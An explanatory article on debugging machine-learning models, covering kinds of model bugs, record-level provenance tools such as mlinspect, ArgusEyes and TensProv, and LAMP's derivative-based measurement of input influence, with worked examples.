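# Provenance and Explanation Tools for Debugging Machine-Learning Models, and Their Reliance on Human Inspection

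## Model bugs and how they are debugged

Provenance and explanation tools help people find out why a machine-learning model makes mistakes. A provenance tool records or computes which inputs and processing steps produced an output. An explanation tool gives some account of how the model reached its output, such as a list of influential words or a short set of rules. Both leave the diagnosis to a person, usually a data engineer, who prepares training data and trains and maintains models. Researchers have also built programs that try to diagnose mistakes, and sometimes repair them, without a person judging each case.

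### A small classifier

A spam filter for the comments on a news site is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. To build one, an engineer collects old comments and a moderator marks each as spam or ordinary. Each marked comment is a training example, and the mark is its label. A preparation program then turns each comment into features, measurable properties that a model can calculate with. The simplest features are counts of how often each word occurs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a filter of this kind on 4,147 emails.

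The model assigns each word a number called a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a comment and converts the sum *s* into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If "free" has the weight 2.0, "link" 1.0 and "thanks" −1.5, the comment "Thanks, free link" has a sum of 1.5 and a spam probability of about 0.82, so the filter blocks it.

If the moderator labelled that comment ordinary, the filter is wrong, and the loss measures how wrong. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is about 1.7 for this comment, but would be only 0.2 if the label were spam. Training makes many small changes to the weights to reduce the average loss. The gradient guides these changes by giving how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. For this comment, the gradient is about 0.82 for each of the three weights. A training program that moves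 by a tenth of the gradient subtracts 0.082 from all three, and the spam probability drops from 0.82 to 0.78. The program then does the same for the other comments, and repeats the process many times. Each comment changes the weights of the words it contains, so a word's final weight reflects the combined effect of all the comments that contain it.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the finished filter classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for examples that the engineer held back from training (Koh and Liang held back 1,035 emails). A model with high training accuracy and much lower test accuracy has overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

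Neural networks work on the same principle with more layers. Each layer has units called neurons that compute new features from the previous layer's output. The last layer makes the decision. The largest networks have many billions of weights, and an engineer can rarely tell what an individual neuron stands for.

### What counts as a bug

Suppose readers of the news site complain that the filter marks ordinary comments as spam. This may be a model bug, which is undesired behaviour of a trained model that changing its data, training or weights could correct.

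In *MODE*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) used "model bug" for undesirable behaviour in general and then gave it a narrower, formal meaning. A model with a given structure has a bug if its test accuracy for some label is lower than it would be if the training data matched the real world perfectly. Nobody can compute that ideal accuracy, so they counted any improvement in the test score as a bug fix. An engineer can therefore confirm that a bug existed only by fixing it. Until then, a comment filter's errors, for example, might come from a bug or from comments on which two moderators would also disagree.

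*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a bug more broadly, as any imperfection that makes a system's actual condition differ from its required one. The requirement may concern privacy or robustness as well as correctness. This definition avoids the uncomputable ideal, but somebody has to state the requirement. If one site welcomes links to readers' own blogs and another bans them, the same filter could have a bug on one site and not on the other.

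### Four places where the cause can lie

The readers' complaint does not reveal where the trouble started. At least four different faults would produce it.

| Place | Why the filter blocks ordinary comments | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Moderators marked comments as spam because they disliked them | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Preparation code | A script shifts the labels by one row, so comments take their neighbours' labels | Correct the script, rebuild the data and retrain |
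| Training program | The loss counts a missed spam comment a hundred times as heavily as a blocked ordinary one | Change the loss and retrain |
| Learned weights | "Thanks" has a high spam weight because the spam in the sample happened to be polite | Add more varied comments and retrain, or alter the weights |

Unlike the other entries in the table, the learned weights come entirely from the data and the training program, so any fault in them originates there. They are still worth listing separately, because a model can learn a coincidental pattern in the data even when every label is correct and all the code works as intended.

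Faults in preparation code are easy to overlook because the code often runs without raising an error. Meijer, Sandahl and Varró (2026), in *Data-aware Static Analysis*, give an example of five lines of Python that load a table and train a support vector classifier, a standard model that separates categories by drawing a boundary between them. If the columns of the table have very different scales, the model overfits badly, and adding one line that rescales them fixes this. An engineer has to check both the code and the data to tell whether that line is missing, because somebody may have rescaled the data before saving the file.

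Classifications of model bugs vary. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses only two groups, data faults (mislabelled, missing or duplicate entries and outliers) and program faults, which include faulty data-preparation code. Its benchmark lists 34 faults in hyperparameters (settings a person chooses before training, such as the step size), 20 in the quality of training data and 14 in missing or wrong preprocessing. The benchmark contains only faults that the researchers could use, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is in practice.

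Several faults can also act together. Zhang and colleagues write that low accuracy typically results from the combined effect of the data, the learning program and the underlying software library, and that an error in one component may grow or disappear as it passes through the others.

### The steps of debugging

Debugging a model involves noticing a failure, finding its cause, fixing it and checking the fix. According to Meijer and colleagues, developers still do most of this by hand. They train the model, look through the results, and decide whether a poor result comes from a bug or from choosing the wrong type of model. Then they search the data and the pipeline (the chain of steps from source data to trained model), fix what they find, retrain and start again.

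To notice a failure, someone has to know what the right output would have been. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and it is acute in machine learning because people build models to answer questions whose answers they do not have. A test set provides the right outputs for a sample of cases, but people had to label those cases, and the sample may not resemble the data the model later receives. A test set can also be useless for measuring accuracy. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes a project that estimated food waste from photographs, in which 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training data.

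Fault localization means narrowing the cause of a failure down to particular data, code, layers or neurons. A repair is a change to data, code or weights that should remove the bug without creating others.

Zhang and colleagues describe regression testing as the step in which developers make sure that a repair solves the reported problem and introduces no new ones. For the comment filter, developers must check more than whether the readers who complained can now post, since a filter that let every comment through would pass that test. Retraining can also change all the weights at once, so correcting a few labels may change how the filter classifies comments unrelated to the complaint.

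### Why stepping through the code does not work

With ordinary software, a developer can run the program on the failing input, follow its variables line by line, and compare them with the values they should have. The first wrong value usually leads to the code that needs changing.

The same exercise on the spam filter finds no error. The program correctly looks up three weights, adds them, applies the formula and returns 0.82. A developer can trace that score back to the weight of 2.0 for the word "free", but no further, because nothing in the program shows why the weight is 2.0 rather than 0.5.

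*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes an invented developer, Alice, who trains a classifier to tell vehicles from animals. It classifies a small car as an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in her training data as animals. Alice does not know this, and she works backward from the wrong output, as she would with any program. But the output depends on every weight, and every weight depends on every training example, so she cannot rule out any weight or example as the cause.

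She then changes the label of one training example and retrains the model, but the result stays the same. The classification shifts noticeably only when she changes the labels of several cars together. Chakarov and colleagues compare this with an election won by 56 votes to 45, in which changing any single vote would not change the outcome. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because each trial requires retraining the model and a training set the size of Koh and Liang's contains about 8.6 million pairs of emails, even before counting larger groups.

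Alice's case also shows why it matters how far back the search goes. Correcting the five labels would give her a working classifier, but unless she also fixed the script, the same error would return with the next batch of pictures.

Reading a model's weights directly can fail to reveal a bug. Koh and Liang tried it on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, choosing only children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been. The model then misjudged many children in the test set, but the weight for "child" did not stand out, as 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. The conditions favored reading the weights, because the model was simple and had one weight per named feature.

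Neural networks are even harder to debug. Krishnan and Wu note in *PALM* (2017) that every training example has some effect on every prediction, and that in such models the most similar examples are not reliably the ones that mattered. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues write in *Explanatory Debugging* (2010) that learned programs have no "source code" that directly represents their logic. Ma and colleagues add that a misbehaviour usually involves many neurons, and they concluded in 2018 that engineers could not patch weights as they patch lines of code and had to retrain on better data instead.

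### Inspection and automation

If neither the code nor the weights show the cause, an engineer needs some other way in. In their review of related work, Ma and colleagues divided the available tools in two. They cited four works that offer data engineers provenance or explanations, and wrote: "They require human inspection, while MODE is an automated technique." The four are these:

- Influence functions, which Koh and Liang took from statistics, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.
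- PALM, by Krishnan and Wu, imitates a complex model with a simpler one that sorts the training data into groups, and so leads a developer from a wrong prediction to a group of examples worth examining.
- Explanatory debugging, by Kulesza and colleagues, shows users the reasons for a prediction and lets them correct those reasons.
- LAMP, which Ma, Aafer and colleagues (2017) built, uses derivatives to score how much each input matters to an output.

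MODE, for its part, looks for the neurons behind a misclassification and selects training data to correct it.

The sentence fairly describes what each tool provides, but it groups together tools with different purposes. Explanatory debugging was for end users, such as the owner of a personal spam filter. Kulesza and colleagues wanted the owner to inspect the program because nobody else can judge whether it sorts their mail correctly. Koh and Liang offered influence functions partly to reduce inspection, by identifying which training examples an expert should look at first. MODE locates and repairs bugs, but it requires labelled test data and an accuracy threshold chosen in advance.

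"Automated" and "requires human inspection" describe individual steps better than whole tools. Systems from 2026 differ in which steps need a person. In DeepFix, agents built on language models read the results of automatic checks on data and models, rank the likely causes and suggest fixes. Seydou and Sharma nonetheless consider human validation necessary because language models can produce false findings.

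*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes a larger example from training a language model with 11.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages had produced 1,053 subsets of data. When someone asked a pilot version of the model for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. AI agents identified the pattern, wrote detectors for it and searched all the subsets. People then decided what to investigate first, and the agents traced the fault to poorly filtered synthetic text in an open-source collection of questions and answers. The agents could propose a fix, but a person had to approve it before it went into the pipeline.

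## Recording how training data was prepared

Engineers use provenance when they suspect a fault in the source data or the preparation code. If the comment filter learned from wrong labels, they want to find the mislabelled comments in the source table or the script that scrambled the labels.

### Runs, columns and records

Provenance can link whole files, columns or individual rows. Run-level provenance connects a trained model to the dataset version, code version and settings that produced it. For the comment filter, it might show that Tuesday's model was trained on Monday's download of the comments, with a loss that penalized missed spam very heavily. Column-level provenance connects each feature and label to columns of the source tables, so it might show that the filter used a comment's text but not its author's region. Record-level provenance connects each output row to the source rows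 that went into it.

Suppose a moderator admits to labelling comments carelessly for a week. A run-level record shows the engineer which models used the file with those labels. Column-level provenance confirms that the models learned from the label column. The engineer needs record-level provenance to list the training examples that should be checked.

A full record also contains facts that no program can observe. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists what a dataset's record should contain, including the source, whether the data are real or synthetic, who collected them, how and when, the criteria for including or excluding items, and each preprocessing step with a person and a date. People have to write down much of this information.

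Records about training data are often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audits the origins and licences of public datasets. In its first audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and had error rates of over 50%. In 2024 Longpre, Singh and colleagues extended the work to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the content inside them came from sources that restricted commercial use. Someone who read only the dataset's licence would have missed this. The audits did not examine preparation steps, so they are indirect evidence about pipelines, but a licence is a short entry and should be one of the easier things to record.

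Preparation steps are easier to record than licences because programs carry them out, and another program can record them as they run. Without automatic recording, the details tend to be lost. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes datasets that go through many improvised transformations, which the datasets' makers cannot later reconstruct when they try to repeat the work.

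### Writing provenance as a polynomial

A small example shows what record-level provenance contains. The news site has a table of comments and a table of accounts.

| Row | Account | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*1 | Ann | Free link | spam |
| *c*2 | Ben | Thanks | ordinary |
| *c*3 | Cleo | Free link | spam |
| *c*4 | Ben | Nice photo | ordinary |
| *c*5 | Dev | I disagree | ordinary |

| Row | Account | Region |
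|---|---|---|
| *a*1 | Ann | North |
| *a*2 | Ben | North |
| *a*3 | Cleo | North |
| *a*4 | Dev | South |

The preparation script joins the tables by matching each comment with the account row that has the same name. It then keeps only comments from the North, drops every column except the text and the label, and merges rows that have become identical.

Each source row has a symbol, and the operations combine the symbols by fixed rules. A join multiplies the symbols of the two rows it combines, because the result needs both. Merging duplicates adds their expressions, because either one would have been enough to produce the row. A filter leaves the expressions of the surviving rows unchanged. The result is a polynomial for each training example:

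| Text | Label | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free link | spam | *c*1·*a*1 + *c*3·*a*3 |
| Thanks | ordinary | *c*2·*a*2 |
| Nice photo | ordinary | *c*4·*a*2 |

The simplest use is to identify a training example's source rows. If "Free link" looks wrong, the engineer should look at the comments by Ann and Cleo. The engineer can also trace a source row to the training examples that depend on it. *a*2 occurs in two polynomials, so an error in Ben's account row could have affected two training examples.

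The engineer can also work out the effect of a deletion without running the script again, by setting the deleted row's symbol to 0 and all the others to 1. If Cleo asks the site to delete her comment, *c*3 becomes 0 and the first polynomial is 1·1 + 0·1 = 1, so the example stays in the training data. Deleting Ben's account row makes the other two polynomials 0, so both examples disappear. Setting every symbol to 1 gives the number of ways the script could produce each row. "Free link" has the value 2, the number of copies there would have been if the script had not merged duplicates.

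Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen set out the general theory of data provenance in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). Many systems store a simpler version called why-provenance, which lists the source rows that contributed to an output but omits the algebraic expression showing how they were combined.

Dev's comment *c*5 appears in none of the polynomials, so it is missing from the training data. To learn whether the join or the filter removed it, the engineer has to inspect the intermediate tables. The polynomials also don't show whether "Free link" should have been labelled spam.

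Some operations do not suit this notation. If a script fills in missing ages with the average age, every filled-in value depends on every row that had an age, so listing those rows would not narrow down where the value came from. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) calls such operations contextual. Its system keeps a full copy of each contextual operation's input table so that it can recompute individual values later.

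### How mlinspect follows a script

Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2021) say in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* that most data scientists will not spend time adding logging statements to their code. They therefore built mlinspect, a library that works out a pipeline's steps from ordinary Python code. It looks mainly for what they call data distribution bugs, in which a preparation step changes how well the data represent different groups.

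Their example is a script that predicts which hospital patients are at risk of serious complications. It uses pandas, a library for tables, and scikit-learn, a library for machine learning. The script joins a table of patients to a table of clinical histories, calculates the average number of complications in each age group, keeps patients from certain counties, fills in missing values and trains a neural network. mlinspect processes it as follows:

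1. Python's own parser turns the script into a tree of expressions. mlinspect adds links from the place where the script defines each variable to the places where it uses it.
2. It wraps the function calls in code that captures their inputs and results, and then runs the script once.
3. During the run, it looks up the name and library of each function. It recognises "merge" in pandas as a join, for instance. The operations it recognises become the nodes of a graph, and arrows between them show how the data flow.
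4. It matches the output rows of each operation to the input rows. Rescaling or encoding a column keeps the rows in order, so the seventh row stays the seventh row. For filters, joins and splits into training and test data, mlinspect adds a temporary column of row identifiers, lets the operation run, and removes the column again.
5. It copies any annotations on the input rows to the matching output rows. If the annotation is a row identifier, the result is record-level provenance.
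6. After each operation, it counts how many rows belong to each group that the user has named. If the proportions have changed by more than a set threshold, it issues a warning and points to the operation.

The annotations matter because scripts often discard the column that identifies a group. The hospital script drops the age group column before it filters by county, so an engineer looking at the filtered table could no longer count the older patients. mlinspect can still count them because it writes each patient's age group into the annotation when the script drops the column.

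mlinspect has to identify each operation, so it works only on code built from library functions it supports. The 2021 prototype covered only part of pandas and scikit-learn, and it did not yet support custom functions, loops or branches. Grafberger and colleagues considered these limits acceptable because an analysis of several million notebooks (files that mix code and its results) had found that more than half used pandas and that over 80% of the code cells had little or no branching or looping.

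### A join that loses the older patients

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are 60 or older. It began keeping clinical histories electronically a few years ago, and many older patients' histories are only on paper. The join drops every patient without an electronic history.

| Age group | Before the join | After the join | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 700 | 665 | 70% | 91.7% |
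| 60 or older | 300 | 60 | 30% | 8.3% |

The script runs without an error and produces a table of 725 patients that looks normal. The overall test accuracy may look normal too, because the test data come from the same table and contain few older patients. mlinspect compares the share of older patients before and after the join and detects a relative drop of 72%. Because this exceeds the 30% threshold, it marks the join as a possible bug.

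Whether losing the older patients is a mistake depends on what the hospital wants. If the model is for all patients, the engineer should find the paper records or collect other data. If the hospital will use the model only in a clinic for people under 60, the loss does no harm, and the mistake may be that 60 older patients are still in the data. The numbers are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the table could show which case applies.

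Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) write in *mlinspect* that bias detection "cannot be fully automated" but that tools can help pinpoint particular data issues. Their smallest example has two people aged 60 and two aged 20. A postcode filter removes one of the younger pair, changing the age split from 50/50 to about 66/33. In the hospital script demonstration, filtering by county changes the racial makeup of the data because county and race are correlated. mlinspect highlights the filter, the matching line of code, and the counts before and after. The user has to discover the correlation, decide to add another county to the filter, and run the checks again.

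Checking each operation against a threshold can also miss harmful changes. If three successive filters each reduce the share of older patients by a fifth, the share falls from 30% to 24%, then 19.2%, then 15.4%. It nearly halves, but no single filter crosses a threshold set at a 30% relative drop. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, identifies this as a limitation of mlinspect, which examines operations one at a time and can miss problems that span several. A filter that removes 95% of every group would also pass, because each group's share stays the same, but it might leave only a few people in the smallest group.

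The script that gives comments their neighbours' labels, one of the four faults in the comment filter, would be even harder to catch because it barely changes the proportions. Row matching may not reveal it either, since mlinspect assumes that operations such as encoding keep rows in order. If the labels shift during a step where mlinspect makes this assumption, the provenance will link each label to the wrong comment and still look normal.

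Grafberger and colleagues measured how much running time mlinspect adds on tables of 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows. The added time grew in proportion to the number of rows. Most of it came from intercepting the operations and reading their data, so running several checks at once took little longer than running one. Individual steps become noticeably slower because pandas and scikit-learn rely on compiled code, while mlinspect runs in Python. The developers expected the slowdown to matter little, since training usually takes much longer than data preparation.

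### Screening a whole pipeline with ArgusEyes

Checking proportions after each step cannot reveal a wrong label, or a test example that also occurs in the training data. To find these errors, a program has to compare the finished data with the sources. *Screening Native ML Pipelines with "ArgusEyes"* (Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this, built on top of mlinspect. ArgusEyes runs the pipeline and saves the source tables, the encoded training and test data, the labels, the predictions, and the provenance polynomials that connect them. It then uses templates for common tasks such as classification to identify the role of each saved table.

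One fault it looks for is data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training and makes the test score too high. With record-level provenance, a program can check whether any source row contributed to both the training data and the test data. If comment *c*2 contributed to both, the split has failed. If only Ben's account row *a*2 did, because he wrote one comment in each part, it is less clear whether there is leakage. A shared region is probably harmless, but a column that counts how many of Ben's comments moderators have removed could reveal the labels in the test data.

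ArgusEyes can look for label errors using scores that estimate how much each training example helps or harms the model (a kind of training-data attribution). A strongly negative score is a reason to check the label. But the method scores encoded rows, and a moderator cannot check a label against a list of numbers such as 0, 1, 0, 0.23. Provenance links each row to the comment it came from, with its text, author and original label.

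A training example's score is easy to assign to a source row when one comment produces one example. But in the example above, removing *c*1 alone changes nothing, because *c*3 still produces the same "Free link" example, so *c*1 should not receive the whole score. Removing Ben's account row, *a*2, removes two examples, and the effect of losing both can differ from the sum of the separate effects, much as Alice's classifier barely changed until she altered several car labels together. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) therefore treats scoring source rows as a separate problem, which earlier methods did not address because they assumed a single table of numbers.

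Provenance can also reconnect predictions with columns that the model never used. In *Reconstructing and Querying ML Pipeline Intermediates*, Schelter (2023) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful. His prototype joins the test predictions to the product category and star rating in the source tables. An engineer can then query the average loss in each category to see where the model does badly. Without provenance, the engineer would have to rewrite the pipeline to keep those columns, and might introduce bugs.

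Engineers can run ArgusEyes as part of continuous integration, the automatic tests that many software teams run whenever code changes. *Proactively Screening Machine Learning Pipelines with ArgusEyes* (2023) demonstrates it on mislabelled images, leakage in a price-prediction pipeline, and unfair results in credit scoring. These prepared demonstrations show that the same mechanism can serve very different checks, but they do not establish how many faults ArgusEyes would find, or how many false alarms it would raise, in pipelines whose faults are not already known.

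### Tracking only columns or runs

Some questions can be answered without record-level provenance. For example, if a company learns that a supplier has been sending corrupted postcodes, it first needs to know which of its models use postcodes.

Vamsa, a system from Namaki, Floratou and colleagues (2020), analyses Python scripts to work out which columns of a dataset became features or labels, using a knowledge base about machine-learning libraries. The team tried it on 26,000 real scripts and measured its accuracy on a smaller, hand-labelled set. Precision (the share of reported links that were correct) and recall (the share of correct links that Vamsa reported) ranged from 90.4% to 99.1%, and a script of average size took milliseconds. Namaki and colleagues also describe using Vamsa to identify models affected by corrupted data. It is fast enough to search all of a company's scripts, but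 a company that relied on the results to withdraw models would have to allow for the links Vamsa misses. Vamsa also cannot trace the damage to particular rows, so if only a hundred postcodes were wrong, every model that used the postcode column would still be suspect.

MLflow, a widely used tracking system, stores the settings and results of each training run, along with files such as the finished model. Engineers have to add logging statements to their code, and anything they don't log is missing from the record. When a model gets worse, they can compare its run with an earlier one to see what changed. The comparison could quickly reveal the excessive penalty for missed spam if someone had logged the weights in the loss.

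Padovani and colleagues built yProv4ML to record more than MLflow does while keeping similar commands. It sorts what it logs into parameters (such as the step size), metrics (such as the loss or energy used), and artifacts (such as model files and source code). It also labels each item as an input or output and saves the result in a standard format that other provenance programs can read. The developers planned to also record the commands users typed and code changes between runs, which would help document the improvised transformations that people forget.

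They used yProv4ML in a study of image models for atmospheric science on Frontier, a US supercomputer. The study trained models of four sizes, from 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 8 to 128 graphics processors. With so many similar runs, a record of each run's settings and energy use is valuable in itself. The records were too large at first because the library wrote long series of measurements as text. Moving the measurements to separate files in formats designed for numbers reduced one record from 39.82 MB to between 2 and 3 MB. Such a record identifies the dataset of 800,000 satellite image patches, but it would not help anyone find a damaged patch.

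### Record-level systems since 2025

Early record-level systems needed a lot of memory or depended on details of the libraries they monitored. Belhajjame and colleagues could not get mlinspect to run on Python 3.13.2. They blame the way it intercepts library functions, which stops working as the libraries change. Their own system, TensProv, puts each table in a wrapper that detects when the user's code changes the table.

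TensProv saves memory by storing row numbers instead of a separate record for each cell. In one of its examples, a join combines a table of four people with a table of two names. Output row 1 combines row 2 of the first table with row 1 of the second, so TensProv stores the numbers 1, 2 and 1. For steps that add, drop or combine columns, it also stores a short string of zeros and ones. The string 10011 means that the first, fourth and fifth of five columns survived. TensProv can work out the origin of any single cell from the row numbers and these strings.

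Belhajjame and colleagues compared TensProv with an earlier system by Chapman and colleagues that records every cell. On a pipeline with 32,561 census records, TensProv needed 10.44 MB and the older system about 4 GB. Capturing the provenance took less than two seconds for each of the three pipelines they tested, and answering a question about a row took milliseconds. When they joined two synthetic tables of about 2.4 and 2.6 million rows, TensProv needed 14.58 MB and the older system failed. They report two conflicting figures for one of the smaller joins, 6.50 MB and about 29 MB, but even the larger is about a hundredth of what the older system used.

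All these systems stop recording once the training data are ready, so they do not show what happens to an example during training, where the program may use it many times or not at all. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that extends the record to this stage. For each example, FG-Trac logs whether the engineer assigned it to training or testing, when the program used it, and which version of the model resulted. It also logs scores for how much the example contributed to particular predictions.

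FG-Trac protects these logs against later changes. It computes a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry, and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It then publishes that hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite. An auditor can detect changes by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published one. In one demonstration, a participant in a brain-imaging study could look up whether a model had trained on their scan and in which training round it was last used.

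FG-Trac's time and storage overhead varied a great deal. For a small image classifier trained on a standard benchmark of 60,000 pictures, one pass through the data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, an increase of less than 2%. For a more complex model of brain scans, a pass took 2.48 times as long on one dataset and 2.93 times as long on another. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests, and neither did the brain-scan model's prediction time. After 100 passes, the log for the pictures had reached 1.2 GB, or about 20 kilobytes per picture. The log for 871 scan subjects was almost as large, at more than 1 megabyte per subject. The small classifier's overhead is therefore a poor guide to the overhead for other models, and nobody has shown that such detailed logging is practical for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

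The hash proves only that nobody has changed an entry since its publication. Chen and colleagues state that FG-Trac does not protect against an operator who bypasses the logging. A moderator's wrong label would also pass every test, since the log would accurately record when the program used it.

### What the programs leave to people

Within the limits described above, these systems can establish some facts on their own. mlinspect can show that a join reduced a group's share of the data, Vamsa can show that a model used a column, and TensProv can show that a training row came from a particular source row. An engineer could find this out by hand, but would have to count rows after every step or search through the tables, and Grafberger and colleagues are probably right that few would do so regularly.

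The systems can also identify a few kinds of fault without human judgment, because they are faults whatever the model is for. For example, some scikit-learn operations cannot handle missing values, so a pipeline that sends them missing values is wrong. Selecting settings on the test data is another such mistake, and Grafberger and colleagues point out that a program could detect it from the graph of operations.

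Most warnings are less clear-cut. mlinspect can search for features with names like "race" or "gender", but whether a model may use them depends on the applicable law. It can also count the patients whose surnames are missing from the word list that the hospital script uses to encode names. The missing surnames are mostly rare non-Western ones. Someone then has to decide whether to find a better list or ask why a medical model uses surnames.

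People also decide what the systems look for. The user of mlinspect names the groups and sets the threshold, and the user of ArgusEyes lists the faults to screen for. Grafberger considers this a weakness of his own and similar systems, because data scientists typically do not know in advance which problems their pipelines have and often discover them only after deployment. He proposes "shadow pipelines", hidden variants of a script that would run while the data scientist is still writing it, test for many problems, and suggest code changes with their expected effects. Users would no longer have to choose the checks, but they would still have to decide whether to accept each suggestion. In the hospital's case, they could do so only if they knew which patients the model was for.

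## Measuring how much each input affects an output

Record-level provenance works best when each output comes from a few source rows, but many algorithms mix their inputs more thoroughly. PageRank, for example, gives a web page a high rank if other high-ranking pages link to it. It starts by giving every page a rank, then repeatedly recalculates each page's rank from the ranks of the pages that link to it until the ranks settle. After one round, a page's rank depends on the pages that link to it directly. After two rounds, it also depends on the pages that link to those, and each further round adds pages one more link away.

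Tainting is a standard way to track which inputs an output depends on. The program labels each input, and every value it calculates receives the labels of all the values used to calculate it. Ma and colleagues ran PageRank with tainting for ten rounds on several graphs (networks of nodes joined by links). In a graph of 1,000 web pages, each final rank depended on an average of 723 starting ranks, and at least one depended on all 1,000. In a graph of 96,401 Twitter accounts, the average was 32,593, far more than an engineer could check.

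Taint labels also don't show how much each input affects an output. Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, give the example of a program that adds 8*a* and *b*/8. A change in *a* has 64 times the effect of the same change in *b*, but the result gets one label from each. Newer systems can still label an output with an input that did not influence it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, has this weakness, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes it for language models' responses. An unnecessary label is safer than a missing one in security, but it gives someone debugging a model another input to inspect.

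### How LAMP calculates derivatives

LAMP, which Ma and colleagues built in 2017, replaces the labels with partial derivatives. A partial derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. LAMP calculates them in three stages:

1. During the real run, it logs which way the program went at each branch and some of the numbers it multiplied. This adds less than 1% to the running time.
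2. It transforms the program into a second program that calculates derivatives. An engineer runs this one only when an output needs investigating.
3. If a small change to an input could have sent the program down a different branch, LAMP starts a separate process that follows the other branch, and then compares the outputs.

The second program applies the rules of calculus to one statement at a time. If *x* = *y* + *z*, the derivative of *x* is the derivative of *y* plus the derivative of *z*. If *x* = *y*·*z*, the derivative of *x* is *z* times the derivative of *y*, plus *y* times the derivative of *z*. Only the multiplication rule uses the values of *y* and *z* themselves, so LAMP does not have to log the values used in additions.

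Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that has two inputs. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, it works as follows:

| Statement | Value | Derivative for *a* | Derivative for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2*a* + 3*b* | 26 | 2 | 3 |
| *q* = *b*² | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| *r* = *p*·*q* | 104 | 4·2 + 26·0 = 8 | 4·3 + 26·4 = 116 |

Tainting would show only that *r* depends on both inputs. The derivatives show that it is 14.5 times as sensitive to *b*.

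The program then takes one branch if *r* is over 100 and another otherwise. Lowering *b* by 0.1 would reduce *r* by roughly 11.6, enough to switch branches, while lowering *a* by 0.1 would reduce it by only 0.8. If 0.1 is the largest change of interest, LAMP starts an extra process for *b* but not for *a*. It reports the difference between the two branches' outputs, because a derivative cannot describe a sudden jump. Such cases were rare. Allowing inputs to vary by 10% led to two extra processes across all the test data, and 40% led to 20.

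### An obscure account in the top 50

Ma and colleagues used PageRank to rank accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In each round, an account receives a contribution from each of its followers:

contribution = damping × follower's rank × (weight of this edge ÷ sum of the follower's outgoing edge weights)

Damping is a constant, often 0.85. The edge weight should reflect how actively the follower responds to the account. The researchers who prepared the dataset multiplied the number of comments and reposts by a constant, then subtracted the number of posts the follower ignored.

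Most of the ranks looked plausible, but Ma and colleagues noticed that Yangqi, an unknown account with fewer than 200 followers, was in the top 50. They used LAMP to draw a provenance graph, in which larger circles mean higher ranks and thicker lines mean larger derivatives. For comparison, they drew one for Kai-Fu Lee, a technology-industry celebrity, whose rank came from many accounts of different sizes. Yangqi's graph had one very thick line from the tiny circle for an account called Qing Fei. The researchers had to recognise that this was odd. They then checked Qing Fei's edges and found that many had negative weights.

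Suppose the edge from Qing Fei to Yangqi has a weight of 10 and Qing Fei's other outgoing edges have weights that add up to −9. The outgoing weights then total 1, so the derivative is 0.85 × 10 ÷ 1 = 8.5, and Yangqi receives 8.5 times Qing Fei's rank in each round. If no weight is negative, no edge's weight can exceed the total, so the derivative for a direct link in one round cannot exceed 0.85.

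A one-line check for negative weights would have found the fault without a graph, but nobody had thought to write one. Ma and colleagues chose a new constant that ruled out negative weights, and Yangqi's rank fell. LAMP could not help them choose the constant, which depends on how much an ignored post should count against an account.

### Running time and the size of the derivatives

Ma and colleagues tested LAMP on 12 algorithms, including several versions of PageRank and two methods for estimating probabilities. LAMP added an average of 250% to the running time, compared with 1,133% for tainting, which has to merge very large sets of labels. LAMP also added 20% to memory use, compared with 41% for tainting.

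Between 87% and 96% of the derivatives were below one millionth, and at most 0.08% were above one thousandth. For an output with 100,000 inputs, an engineer who looked only at inputs with derivatives above one thousandth would inspect at most about 80. To check the derivatives, the researchers repeatedly picked an input with a derivative above one thousandth, changed it by 10% and ran the program again. The observed effects differed from the predicted ones by about 0.00001 or less on average.

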